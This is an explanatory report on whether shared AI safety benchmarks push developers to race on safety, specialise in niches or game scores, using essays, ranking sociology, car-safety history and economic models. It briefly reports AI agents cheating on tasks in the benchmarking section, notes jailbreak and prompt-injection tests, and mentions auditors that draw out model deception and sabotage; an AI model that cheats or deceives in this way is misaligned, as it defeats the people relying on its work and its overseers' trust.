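# Do Shared Safety Benchmarks Make AI Developers Compete on Safety or Specialise?

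## The question and the evidence that bears on it

A shared safety benchmark is a test or grading scheme for comparing the safety of several AI developers under the same rules. These developers are companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of the people who build and promote these benchmarks hope that publishing the scores will both inform the public and lead developers to compete on safety, as they already do on coding and mathematics.

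Developers scored on a shared benchmark may instead settle at different levels of safety, look for customers who care about something else, or learn to raise their scores without improving what the benchmark is meant to measure. It is also unclear whether developers need a shared benchmark to compete on safety.

### Tests of models and grades of companies

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring how a model does on them. The tasks may be a fixed list of questions, or another AI model can examine the one being tested. Duan's essay *Race to the Top* argues for building more benchmarks for AI safety. Duan told a reader who asked for a definition that a benchmark should let laboratories and researchers compare themselves with each other fairly.

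The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, is an example of shared safety benchmarking. One of its tests gives ordinary jobs to AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. Another tries to get help with chemical weapons using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and measures the chance that one attempt succeeds. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In early December the site had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Coverage was uneven, with 54 models on the chemical weapons test and 20 on the cheating test, so readers could compare some developers on some hazards, but not yet all developers on all hazards.

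The words "under the same rules" matter. Different laboratories ran TruthfulQA, an older test of whether models give truthful answers, in different ways, and Duan complains that this made their scores hard to compare.

A company's grade, unlike a model's test score, measures how well the company manages risk. The rater (a body that tests, grades or certifies products or companies) judges this from the developer's policies and disclosures. A developer can raise its grade by publishing a good policy without changing any of its models, and it can retrain a model to do better on a test while still managing risk carelessly. Each test score applies to a particular model, and one company's models can differ widely. For example, two of Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs on Gray Swan's test. Grades cover matters that can't be tested by prompting a model, such as whether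 managers would hold back a dangerous model, but they depend on the rater's judgement and on what the company chooses to disclose.

### Two developers, two tests

Suppose two developers, Aspen and Birch, run their models on the same two safety tests. The misuse test measures how often a model refuses requests for help with weapons. The injection test measures how often an agent ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer.

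Each extra point costs Aspen $1 million on the misuse test and $2 million on the injection test. Birch pays $2 million on misuse and $1 million on injection. Aspen therefore has a comparative advantage in misuse, meaning that its cost of improving on misuse, relative to injection, is lower than Birch's. Birch has a comparative advantage in injection. A year later, both developers take the tests again.

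| What happened | Aspen: misuse / injection | Birch: misuse / injection |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 / 50 | 50 / 60 |
| Race on safety | 85 / 80 | 80 / 85 |
| Niches on safety | 90 / 50 | 50 / 90 |
| Niches away from safety, Birch only | 90 / 85 | 50 / 60 |
| Niches away from safety, both | 60 / 50 | 50 / 60 |
| Score gaming | 85 / 80 | 80 / 85 |
| Indifference | 60 / 50 | 50 / 60 |

In a safety race, each developer raises its safety because the other has done so or might. Here the race costs each of them $85 million.

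Niche specialisation is cheaper. Developers settle on different strengths or customers and stop trying to match one another on the rest. If Aspen works only on misuse and Birch only on injection, each gains 30 points for $30 million. Economists call this horizontal differentiation, where buyers rank the products differently according to taste or use. A bank whose agents read strangers' emails would prefer Birch, and a school might prefer Aspen. Both developers now average 70, up from 55. A rater that published only the average would report that the two were equally safe and much improved, although Aspen's agents are as easy to hijack as they were a year ago. A safety floor, a minimum level that every developer has to meet, would expose this weakness if the rater set it at 70 on each test separately.

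Developers can also specialise in something other than safety, such as price, coding skill or a pleasant manner. If only Birch does this while Aspen works on both safety tests, the result is vertical differentiation, where products differ on a scale that all buyers rank the same way. All buyers agree that Aspen is safer, and Birch sells to those who would rather pay less.

Score gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, for instance by training a model on the test questions. Indifference means that neither developer responds to the published scores, perhaps because nobody whose opinion matters to them reads the results.

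Gaming the benchmark and competing on safety can produce the same scores. A fresh set of questions would tell them apart, because a developer that had only learned the old questions would see its score fall back towards where it started. Indifference also produces the same scores as both developers moving to other niches, and telling those two apart requires evidence from outside the safety tests about what the companies sell and to whom.

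Aspen and Birch might both have improved because someone published a better training method or because a law required it, rather than in response to each other. That would be welcome, but it would not be a race. Showing a race requires evidence of why each developer improved, which the scores do not provide. Real developers may also show a mix of outcomes, racing on one hazard and ignoring another.

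### The hope of a race to the top

The phrase "race to the top" reverses an older worry about a race to the bottom, in which rivals cut back on safety to release sooner. Duan's *Race to the Top* makes the fullest argument that benchmarks could bring about a race to the top. Researchers already chase records on established tests, and a widely accepted test sets the standard for impressive work. On Duan's account, a laboratory that cared only about prestige and revenue would do just enough on safety to keep its customers' trust, and would prefer sketchy benchmarks or none, because a good one would force it to spend more. A laboratory that cared only about safety would need no such push. Duan thinks today's leading laboratories want safety as well as prestige and revenue, and for them a respected safety benchmark makes safety a source of prestige.

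Duan's precedent is a voluntary safety contest that an employers' association ran in the Finnish building trade. Inspectors visited sites without notice. More than 70% of building sites took part, and the contest prevented an estimated 4,000 accidents a year. This is encouraging, but an inspector can see a missing guard rail, whereas a test may not reveal a model's dishonesty.

A footnote in the essay also describes how the opposite could happen. A laboratory might build a benchmark for the hazard it already handles best, to draw attention to that hazard and advertise its advantage. Aspen would then pay for misuse tests and Birch for injection tests, and the benchmarks would help push the two laboratories to specialise.

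Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the race to the top among its company values in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. The document describes a situation in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that "the market agrees". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the company had sought "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", but conceded that commercial incentives can also drive a race to the bottom.

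Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how this is supposed to work. He says Anthropic wants to show by example that responsible practices are possible and to use "market-like forces" to spread them. He denies that the idea is to build safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. He says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies "become much more interested in" the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

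Amodei does not name the practices or companies he has in mind, and he runs the company that looks good in this story, so it is weak evidence for effects that he calls "very strong". The mechanism is still interesting because it involves no benchmark, and a recruit's reason for choosing an employer takes the place of the score in Duan's account.

Anthropic (2026) makes a claim that is easier to check when announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that ties stricter safeguards to more capable models. The company says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version in September 2023. That is at least imitation, although similar frameworks can include safeguards of very different strength.

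In December 2026, Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said he hoped the company's new public tracker of AI model safety would spark a race to the top, according to *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026). In the first results, different developers led on different tests. Gray Swan (2026) says it funds the public tests itself and keeps full editorial control over the findings. It also carries out private evaluations for AI laboratories, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes AI models as well as chips. The tracker is too new to show whether any developer has changed a model because of it.

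### Doubts about the race

In April 2025 Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, published an essay called "Don't rely on a 'race to the top'" in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*. He grants that competition leads companies to fix some faults. When a model is unreliable, customers get upset and the company hurries to fix it. Once one company finds a fix, its rivals come under pressure to find one too. OpenAI and Anthropic both had models with problems of this kind when he wrote.

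But Adler argues that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. Every relevant developer would have to adopt good enough practices, and competition may lead some to do so late or never. Meta, for example, published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic published its own. Adler therefore wants to combine the race with a safety floor of minimum practices. He notes that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never claimed that the race would be enough.

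His concession suggests that a race is most likely over problems customers notice, such as a model that flatters them or wrecks their files. They are much less likely to notice that a model would help a stranger make a pathogen, since the harm would fall mostly on other people. A public benchmark adds the most information about hazards like this, but customers have the least commercial reason to care about them. This seems the most serious difficulty for the idea that a published score will set off a race through the market.

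Biological risk is also hard to measure. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests are no longer strong evidence that the risk is low, but they do not establish that it is high either. Even a developer that wanted to compete on biological safety would have trouble proving that it was ahead.

Other critics accept that Anthropic influences its rivals but object to the direction of that influence. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, responds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic thereby induces two races, one to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and one to the "top". He considers Anthropic's version of the top "woefully inadequate". He also worries a little that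 people who want a job at Anthropic may cite a particular practice because they think it will help them fit in, giving the companies they turn down a false impression of how much that practice matters.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom but looks to regulation, which changes what the market rewards. He calls a few unencumbered companies racing for customers and investment "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race. His argument against leaving safety to the companies leaves open whether a regulator should use shared benchmarks.

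Will Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that the ordinary competition to release products already rewards safety. He says it has given companies strong reasons to build better tools for alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend. His example is Petri, an automated auditor that holds realistic conversations with a model to try to draw out deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour. A second model then scores the exchange. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said of such auditors that "we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that his team can make changes and see whether the score improves. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all made progress.

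Rinehart may well be right about the direction, but falling scores fit several explanations. Better tools could have helped each company without any rivalry over safety. Developers can also overfit to a metric they are trying to improve. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", yet xAI also competes to release models, so release pressure alone does not seem to be enough. He adds that nothing guarantees the trend will hold as capabilities grow.

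### What each kind of evidence can show

Argument is enough to describe a mechanism, such as the recruit who names a reason, and to find the step that fails, but not to measure how strong the mechanism is. Amodei thinks the effects are strong and Adler thinks they are slow and incomplete, but their essays do not contain the data to decide between them.

Researchers can use formal models to derive what rivals would do from explicit assumptions. With Aspen's and Birch's costs, for example, one could calculate how much buyers would have to pay for safety before an $85 million race became more profitable than a $30 million niche. The result is only as reliable as the assumptions about costs and buyers, and those figures are mostly unknown for real AI developers.

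Before-and-after studies compare companies before and after someone began publishing their scores. They come closest to showing cause, especially when they include similar companies that received no score as a comparison. Their findings are hard to apply to AI because they come mostly from industries with older scoring schemes and harms that are easier to count.

Leaderboards, which publicly rank AI models on shared tests of ability, can show whether developers' capability profiles grow more alike or drift apart, but not why. A capability profile is the pattern of a developer's relative strengths and weaknesses, apart from its overall level. A developer may pursue a top coding score because customers pay for coding skill, and that reason does not carry over to refusing requests about weapons. Shared safety tests measure safety directly, but they cover a short period and their test items change.

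If a rater grades companies repeatedly with the same method, the grades can show whether developers with poor marks later changed their policies or disclosed more. Some of those developers may have planned to do so anyway.

Data on buyers can test the claim that "the market agrees". If customers do not choose safer models, any developers that compete on safety must do so for other reasons, such as recruitment, reputation or fear of regulation. Purchases and contracts are better evidence than surveys, since buyers can tell an interviewer that safety matters without acting on it.

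## Arguments on whether competition needs a common criterion

The case for shared safety benchmarks often rests on the belief that companies cannot compete on something until they agree on how to measure it. This may mean that rivals without a common criterion do not compete at all, that they compete but not on safety, or that a common criterion is enough by itself to make them compete on safety. A reader can reject any one of these claims and still accept the others.

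A common criterion is a standard people use to compare the rivals they are choosing between, such as a published score. Part of the disagreement is over whether customers' shared tastes also count.

### Winning over a third party

In *Soziologie der Konkurrenz* (1903, translated into English by Helle, 2008), the German sociologist Georg Simmel calls competition an indirect form of fighting. Two people who fight over a purse want something that one of them already holds, but two merchants compete for money that is still in their customers' pockets, so beating the other merchant achieves nothing by itself. A merchant who persuades the public that his rival is unreliable gains nothing if the public then loses interest in that kind of goods.

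Simmel describes a form of competition in which rivals, such as runners or shopkeepers setting low prices, seem to ignore each other but try harder because each knows how the other is doing. Competition in his sense needs a third party with something to give, and rivals who are aware of each other's performance. It does not need a score, because a runner can see who is ahead and a shopkeeper can read the prices across the street.

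In AI safety, customers are the third party, and they are the ones who lack information. Aspen could test Birch's model to find out how often it refuses weapons requests. Few of their customers could run such a test, and even fewer would. Customers would therefore probably learn more from a shared safety benchmark than the developers would.

Simmel thought that rivals learn through competition what the public wants, sometimes before the public knows it. He also thought that teachers, artists and journalists who compete for a mass audience have to follow its moods, which occasionally makes their work worse. On this view, developers will improve whatever the third party they compete for values, so if users enjoy flattery, competition will produce flattering models.

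### Rivals without a score

NC State's textbook chapter *Competition* defines ecological competition as an interaction between organisms that need the same limited resource, such as food or territory. The definition doesn't mention scores. It requires even less than Simmel's, because two plants in dry soil compete for water without being aware of each other.

Sellers in a market compete for customers' money, which is scarce. Econlib's *What Is Competition* warns against picturing the market as a sporting contest, because there could be a single winner only if every seller were trying to provide the same good.

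*The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) considers rivals that do offer the same thing, using the case of species, and argues that complete competitors cannot coexist. If two species live in the same place and in the same way, and one multiplies even slightly faster, it will eventually displace the other. Hardin imagines a bank with two depositors, one earning 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined funds reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million, in proportion to what each holds. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. If they start with equal amounts and the bank pays interest once a year, the second depositor takes about 47,000 years to hold 99% of the money.

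Hardin also applies the principle to business. A seller who doubts he will be the survivor can form a cartel with his rivals or put out a slightly different product, much as a species survives by occupying a different niche. Niche specialisation is then a response to competition and can happen without a published score. For example, Birch might turn to banks simply because Aspen was winning the schools.

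Hardin held that facts alone cannot prove or disprove his principle. A biologist who finds two similar species living together will go on believing it while looking for a difference between them. *Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply in the journal *Science*, found little justification for the principle as usually formulated and warned that such a maxim could lead people to neglect important evidence. The same mistake is easy to make with AI developers. Any two that stay in business will differ somehow, and calling that difference a niche afterwards does not explain why both survived. An analyst should say in advance which strengths or customers would count as a niche.

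Companies, unlike most species, can watch their rivals and choose a niche. The American sociologist Harrison White built a theory of markets on this in *Where Do Markets Come From?* (1981). In White's account, producers cannot observe demand directly, but they can observe each rival's sales volume and revenue. A producer uses those figures to estimate the revenue each sales volume would bring, then picks the most profitable volume given its own costs and quality. If buyers accept what the producers offer, next year's figures look much like this year's, and each producer keeps its place in the market.

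No one rates White's producers, but they all go by sales and revenue, which need not have anything to do with safety.

The claim that rivals cannot compete without a common criterion is either false or nearly trivial. If the criterion has to be a published score, the claim is false, because AI developers compete for customers, staff and computer chips, and would continue to do so without leaderboards. If customers' willingness to pay counts as a criterion, the claim may be true, but that criterion exists wherever people are buying, so nobody needs to build a benchmark to supply one.

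### Competing for reputation

The claim is more interesting when applied to reputation. Customers' money is scarce with or without a published ranking, but reputation may become scarce only when a ranking is published. Werron and Ringel point out in *Rankings* that one university can produce more research without preventing another from doing the same, and that the two might even collaborate. But once a ranking is published, a university that climbs it pushes another down.

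The two sociologists define a ranking by four elements: a comparison in which one party's gain is another's loss, numbers, a visual form such as a table, and publication. The numbers matter because they introduce small differences, which can lead organisations to see each other as competitors when they might not even have thought they were in the same field. The public matters because the ranked organisations compete for its favour. In *On public forms of competition*, Tobias Werron calls the result "artificial zero-sum games".

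Brankovic, Ringel and Werron (2018), in *How rankings produce competition*, apply this to global university rankings. They argue that universities already competed for status before the rankings, but in a way that was "implicit and inherently local". In their view, the rankings spread one way of talking about excellence around the world and made a reputation for excellence scarce, and their regular publication turned a stable order of status into one where universities could change places.

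One of these sociologists goes further in On Think Tanks' *Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* (2021), arguing that rankings "create the race" rather than merely accelerate it. The more cautious version seems closer to the truth, since Oxford and Cambridge were rivals for centuries before global university rankings existed.

The history of American university rankings also shows that measurement can exist for a long time without much competition over the results. *Theorizing University Rankings* (Brankovic, Ringel and Werron, 2019) begins this history with James McKeen Cattell, a long-time editor of *Science*, who ranked institutions by their "scientific strength" in 1910 and never repeated the exercise. Surveys of academic reputation became regular in the following decades, mainly for scientists and policy makers, although one 1966 report sold about 26,000 copies.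 According to the paper, nobody was much interested in getting universities to compete.

The paper dates the change to the 1980s, when the news magazine *U.S. News & World Report* began to rank colleges. The magazine had a far larger audience than the earlier surveys and published new rankings repeatedly, later on a regular schedule. A college could now expect its place to change from one edition to the next, as a sports club's does from season to season. This history is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove the magazine caused the change. Colleges may already have been recruiting students more widely.

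Enders, in *The Academic Arms Race*, adds that rankings set the rules for universities that belong to the club or want to join it. That could discourage universities from specialising, because they get no credit for excelling at something the ranking leaves out. Similarly, a prominent safety table that covered only misuse would push Birch to compete on misuse, where Aspen has the advantage.

Some shared safety benchmarks do not rank developers. On Think Tanks notes that a ranking has only one first place, whereas ratings and benchmarks need not limit how many can do well. Any number of developers can meet a minimum safety standard, for example. Simmel, in Helle's translation, similarly says that members of religious congregations have no need to compete because there is room for all in God's mansion. A minimum standard may lead developers below it to improve, but it gives the others no reason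 to go further. A ranking gives them a reason to keep improving, and it may also give the leader a reason to keep a good safety method to itself.

### Selling safe cars before crash ratings

Car makers were advertising their cars as safe well before the American government began publishing crash-test ratings in the late 1970s, so their experience is a fair test of whether companies can compete on safety without a common score.

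Ford made safety a main theme of its advertising for the 1956 models. Under the name Lifeguard Design, its cars came with a recessed steering wheel hub, meant to protect the driver's chest, and door latches less likely to burst open in a crash. Lap belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Chevrolet, Ford's main rival, sold more cars that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell.

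The sales figures do not support that conclusion. Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, and the whole American market shrank in 1956 after a record year. Nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without the campaign.

Car buyers in 1956 could compare padding and seat belts in a showroom, but they had no good way to learn whether people in Fords were more likely to survive a crash than people in Chevrolets. Other American makers matched Ford on equipment, offering belts and padding at about the same time and fitting stronger door latches. Some of this work was probably under way before Ford's advertisements appeared, since cars take years to design and all the companies could read the same crash research.

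In 1959 Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin. It let other carmakers use the patent for free and went on to build its reputation around safety, while most larger companies put more emphasis on price, power or style. That looks more like niche specialisation than a race on safety. Rivals did adopt the belt, but laws requiring belts were a significant reason. Sharing the patent is also an odd move for a company trying to stay ahead, although it can be good advertising.

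Car makers did sometimes compete on safety without a common score, so the claim that companies cannot do this is too strong. But they competed on features that buyers could see, and buyers had to trust that the features worked. The claim is much more plausible for hazards that no visible feature addresses.

Safety frameworks are a visible feature that AI developers have copied from each other, much as car makers copied padded dashboards. Frameworks are harder to judge than dashboards, though, and a customer who reads two may not be able to tell which company's models are safer.

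### When a score is enough

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how American law schools responded to the *U.S. News* rankings. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an account of their book, says they drew on more than 200 anonymous interviews with deans, admissions officers and others. Staff became preoccupied with their school's rank and saw applicants' test scores as the quickest way to improve it. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* says universities' reactions to the annual tables range from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. It adds that most educators dislike the methods behind the rankings but cannot ignore them.

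Espeland and Sauder found that law schools moved scholarship money towards applicants with high test scores. Some schools put weaker applicants into part-time programmes, whose students the ranking did not count at the time. The schools were competing on a common criterion, the ranking, but some of their methods did not improve anyone's legal education.

Sauder told the Obermann Center (2013) that the rankings started in the 1980s but that schools didn't really take them seriously until the mid-1990s. A safety benchmark that developers ignore in its first year might likewise influence them later.

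A score makes developers compete only if someone whose choice matters to them acts on it. Werron and Ringel trace modern rankings back to the French critic Roger de Piles, who in 1708 published marks for painters on four qualities, including composition and expression, using the same scale throughout. The painters came from different epochs and many were dead, so the marks could hardly spur them to compete.

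Living institutions have more to gain. Hegglin and Schäfer (2015), in *The Ranking Effect*, examined media portrayals of German universities before and after the Shanghai ranking, a global table, was published. Journalists portrayed the ranked universities as more reputable afterwards. The effect was stronger for universities that placed better, but it did not grow over time. Lower-placed universities seem to have gained too, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reputation in a ranking is zero-sum, unless universities outside the table lost reputation. Better press also does not necessarily bring more students or money, and Werron and Ringel themselves caution against mistaking a ranking's visibility for its impact.

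The score also has to respond to effort. Simmel contrasts competition with gambling, and with the belief that God has already chosen who will be saved. In both cases people want the same prize, but performing better does not improve their chances, so the losers envy the winners without really competing with them. A safety test whose results depended mostly on luck would have the same defect. So would a test that every developer already passed with nearly full marks, because more effort could barely raise their scores.

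The effect of a common criterion depends on what kind of effort raises the score. Aspen would have to spend $25 million to raise its misuse score from 60 to 85 by making its model safer. If it could get the same 25 points for $1 million by training the model on leaked questions, a common criterion would give it a strong reason to cheat.

The reward must also exceed the cost, given what the rival does. Suppose that some customers will buy only from a developer that scores at least 80 on both tests, and that reaching that level would cost either Aspen or Birch $80 million. If these customers are worth $200 million in profit before that cost and divide evenly between the developers that qualify, each developer can expect $100 million and both will invest. If they are worth $120 million, a developer that qualifies alone makes $40 million after the cost, but if both qualify, each loses $20 million.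 One will probably invest while the other stays out, so the result is vertical differentiation even though the benchmark works well. If the customers are worth less than $80 million, neither developer has a reason to invest.

These sums include only what customers will pay, and customers would bear little of the harm from a pathogen. Preventing that harm could be worth far more than $80 million to the public but almost nothing to Aspen or Birch. A regulator could give both developers an incentive to prevent it by setting a large enough fine for scoring below 80, although they might then stop improving once they reached 80.

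## Formal models of rivals judged on a common score

So far, Aspen and Birch could only reach a score of 80 or stay out. Real developers can choose how safe to make their models, and each developer's best choice depends on what its rivals do. Economists study such choices by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company could do better by changing only its own. The equilibrium may be a race, a division into niches, or a market in which one company gives up.

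The models below measure quality and investment in arbitrary units. Their numbers are useful for comparing situations, but they are not estimates for any real developer.

### Choosing a lower quality on purpose

Even if every buyer prefers a safer product and a published score shows which product is safer, sellers might not all end up equally safe. *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982) explains why, using a model in which companies first choose how good their products will be and then set prices. Two companies with equally good products can win customers only by charging less, so they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A company that foresees this does better to offer a worse product than its rival does.

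Textbooks usually teach a simpler version with two companies. How much buyers care about quality, their taste *t*, is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a buyer will pay up to *t* × *q* for a product of quality *q*. Each buyer picks the product whose value to them most exceeds its price, or buys nothing if neither is worth its price. Companies can provide any quality up to 1 at no cost.

Suppose one company, the leader, picks quality 1. If the other, the follower, also picks 1, both earn zero. The follower's best choice is 4/7. The leader then charges 1/4 and sells to 7/12 of potential buyers, while the follower charges 1/14 and sells to 7/24. The remaining eighth buy nothing. Per potential buyer, the leader earns 7/48 and the follower 1/48.

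The follower chooses a lower-quality product even though a better one would cost it nothing. If it raised its quality to 0.9, the leader would cut its own price to about 0.06, and the follower's profit would fall by more than half.

Buyers in this model know exactly how good each product is, as they would with an ideal safety benchmark. The companies still differentiate vertically, with one well behind the other in quality. Better information for buyers is therefore not enough to start a race on quality.

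The result depends on similar products leading to a price war. Price competition is weaker if the products also differ in other ways, or if neither company has the capacity to serve the other's customers. A developer short of computer chips, for example, gains little by undercutting its rivals. The result also depends on buyers differing in how much they will pay for quality. If they all valued it equally, there would be no group of less demanding customers for the follower to serve.

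### Matters of taste

Harold Hotelling's *Stability in Competition* (1929) is the classic model of horizontal differentiation. Two shops choose locations on a street where customers live at even intervals. If both shops charge the same fixed price, customers walk to the nearer one. Each shop gains by moving towards the other, because it keeps the customers behind it and wins some of those in between. The shops end up side by side in the middle.

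Hotelling thought that shops free to set their own prices would cluster too. Fifty years later, Claude d'Aspremont, Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques-François Thisse found a mistake in his argument, in *On Hotelling's "Stability in Competition"* (1979). When the shops are close together, each is tempted to undercut the other and take all its customers, so prices may never settle. In the economists' own version, the inconvenience of walking grows with the square of the distance, and the shops move to opposite ends of the street. If both moved to the quarter points, their prices would halve.

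Hotelling's street could represent how readily a chatbot refuses doubtful requests, from strict at one end to permissive at the other. If the chatbots are free to use, Hotelling's first result suggests that developers will cluster near the strictness the median user prefers. If users pay, one developer may become strict and the other permissive. Neither equilibrium depends on what would be safest for people who don't use chatbots.

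Gabszewicz and Thisse (1986), in *On the Nature of Competition with Differentiated Products*, compare markets where buyers disagree about which product is better with markets where they agree. They find that competition over prices and products affects market stability differently in the two cases. They also point out that the seller of the better product has an absolute advantage over its competitor when buyers agree. In Hotelling's model, where shops choose locations along a street, no location gives a shop this kind of advantage.

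In *Competition in Multi-Characteristics Spaces* (1998), Andreas Irmen and Jacques-François Thisse model two companies that each choose a position on many product characteristics. When one characteristic matters sufficiently more to buyers than the others, the companies take opposite ends on it and the same middle position on all the others. That one difference is enough to prevent a price war, so on everything else each company does best by appealing to the average buyer.

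This gives some hope for safety, since developers could differ in something like manner or coding style and match one another on safety tests. But the companies match at the middle of buyers' tastes, which may not be very safe. Irmen and Thisse's characteristics are also matters of taste, like positions on the street, so their result may not carry over to a scale on which everyone prefers a higher score. The result also assumes that tastes are evenly spread and that buyers' dissatisfaction with a product rises in proportion to the square of its distance from their taste.

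### A contest on several criteria

The companies in these models care about profit, and scores matter to them only by changing what buyers will pay. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, instead leave prices out and assume that developers want to beat each other. The criteria in their model are abilities such as coding and mathematics, but the same formula works for a misuse test and an injection test.

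Each developer divides its investment among the criteria. Its production function describes how much capability it gets from each investment. Developer *i* then receives

payoff to *i* = (1 / (*N* − 1)) × Σⱼ Σₖ *w*ₖ σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ) − *c*(*s*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of developers, and the sums run over every rival *j* and every criterion *k*. The capability of developer *i* on criterion *k* is θᵢₖ, the weight of that criterion is *w*ₖ, and the weights sum to 1. The function σ turns a lead into a probability of winning a comparison, so level rivals each win half the time. The last term is the cost of the developer's total investment, *s*ᵢ. A developer's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus that cost.

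Raman and colleagues use this number as a simple way to represent companies that care about relative performance, spread costly investment over several abilities and differ in what they are good at. They do not claim that developers literally try to maximise the number. They assume that returns to investment diminish fast enough to guarantee that an equilibrium exists.

If two developers have the same production function, an extra million spent on coding helps both equally, and the test applies the same weights to both, so an equilibrium exists in which they invest identically. The paper proves that nearly identical production functions give nearly identical capability profiles, provided the equilibrium is stable enough that small differences in technology don't cause large differences in investment. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two profiles, which ignores their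 overall level. A cosine of 1 means the developers have the same relative strengths, even if one is better at everything.

Developers can have similar profiles without having similar production functions. In one of the paper's examples, the first developer puts all its money into one input and the second puts all its money into the other. Because their production functions also differ, they reach almost the same balance of capabilities, with a cosine of about 0.99999. Predicting whether developers will specialise therefore requires knowing what their investments produce as well as how they divide their budgets.

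Comparative advantage can keep developers' profiles different. Another example in the paper, which fits Aspen and Birch well, has two developers and two equally weighted criteria. An investment of *x* gives a developer a capability of log(1 + *x*) on its strong criterion and a quarter of that on its weak one. Aspen's strengths are therefore 1 on misuse and 1/4 on injection, and Birch's are the reverse. A total investment of *s* costs *s*/18, and the chance of winning follows the logistic curve, which many rating systems use.

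In equilibrium, Aspen invests 1 in misuse and nothing in injection, and Birch does the reverse. Each reaches a capability of about 0.69 on its strong criterion, enough to win two out of three comparisons there. Aspen stops at this point because a little more investment in misuse would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, which exactly equals the cost per unit, while investment in injection would raise it by only 1/36 per unit.

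Each developer wins half of its comparisons overall and has an investment cost of 1/18, which leaves a payoff of 4/9. If neither had invested, each would still have won half of its comparisons, for a payoff of 1/2. The investment leaves both developers worse off, although it gives users safer models.

The paper's general result is that developers' capabilities must stay apart if their costs of improving each capability stay far enough apart. This assumes that the cost differences last. If Birch could hire Aspen's misuse team or copy its published training method, Birch's weakness would shrink, and the niche might too. Safety methods often spread this way, so specialisation in safety may be less durable than specialisation based on, say, private data.

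### One criterion or two

Raman and colleagues do not take this example further. The extensions below are this report's own calculations and use the same payoff formula, cost of *s*/18 and diminishing returns.

| Criteria | Strengths | Investment in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 and 1/4, reversed for the rival | Each invests 1 in its strength, 0 in the other |
| Two | 1 and 3/4, reversed for the rival | Each invests about 1.16 in its strength, 0.62 in the other |
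| Two | 1 on both, for both developers | Each invests 1.25 in both |
| One | 1 for both developers | Each invests 3.5 |
| One | 1 for one developer, 1/2 for the other | The stronger invests about 2.57, the weaker 0.78 |
| One | 1 for one developer, 1/4 for the other | The stronger invests about 2.24, the weaker 0 |

With two criteria, developers specialise completely if the weaker strength is at most 1/2. Above that, each developer also invests in its weak criterion, and their profiles gradually become more similar. When the two strengths are equal, developers have no reason to specialise.

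With only one criterion, developers cannot specialise in different ones, so the outcome depends on how evenly matched they are. Equal developers invest 3.5 each, more than the total of 2.5 that each invests when there are two criteria. This is the clearest race in the table, but neither developer gets ahead, and the hazards that the test omits are unchanged.

The weaker developer stays in only if its strength is above about 0.31. At 1/4 it drops out, because winning a few more comparisons would take so much investment that it does better to accept losing about three in four. The stronger developer then invests 2.24, compared with the 3.5 it would invest against an equal rival.

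A single criterion can therefore make developers compete or make the weaker one drop out, depending on how far apart they are when it is introduced. Under the earlier misuse-only table, Birch would work on misuse if its strength there were 1/2, but would drop out if it were 1/4.

Raman and colleagues note that raters can steer developers by giving a criterion more weight, which makes improving on it more valuable. In the worked example, though, no weight on misuse makes Birch invest in it. As that weight rises, Aspen invests more in misuse and Birch invests less in injection. Once misuse carries more than 7/9 of the total weight, Birch stops investing altogether. A rater that wanted both developers to work on misuse would probably achieve more by publishing a good training method than by changing the weights.

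The contest may also have no stable outcome. In an appendix, the paper considers a single criterion on which capability rises in step with investment and small leads matter a lot. When the developers are level, each gains by moving slightly ahead. If one is ahead and the other has given up, the second can gain by leaping past. Each response gives the other developer a reason to change again. A rater that names one winner in its headline, however narrow the margin, may create a similar contest. Reporting developers within the margin of error as tied would reduce the reward for a tiny lead.

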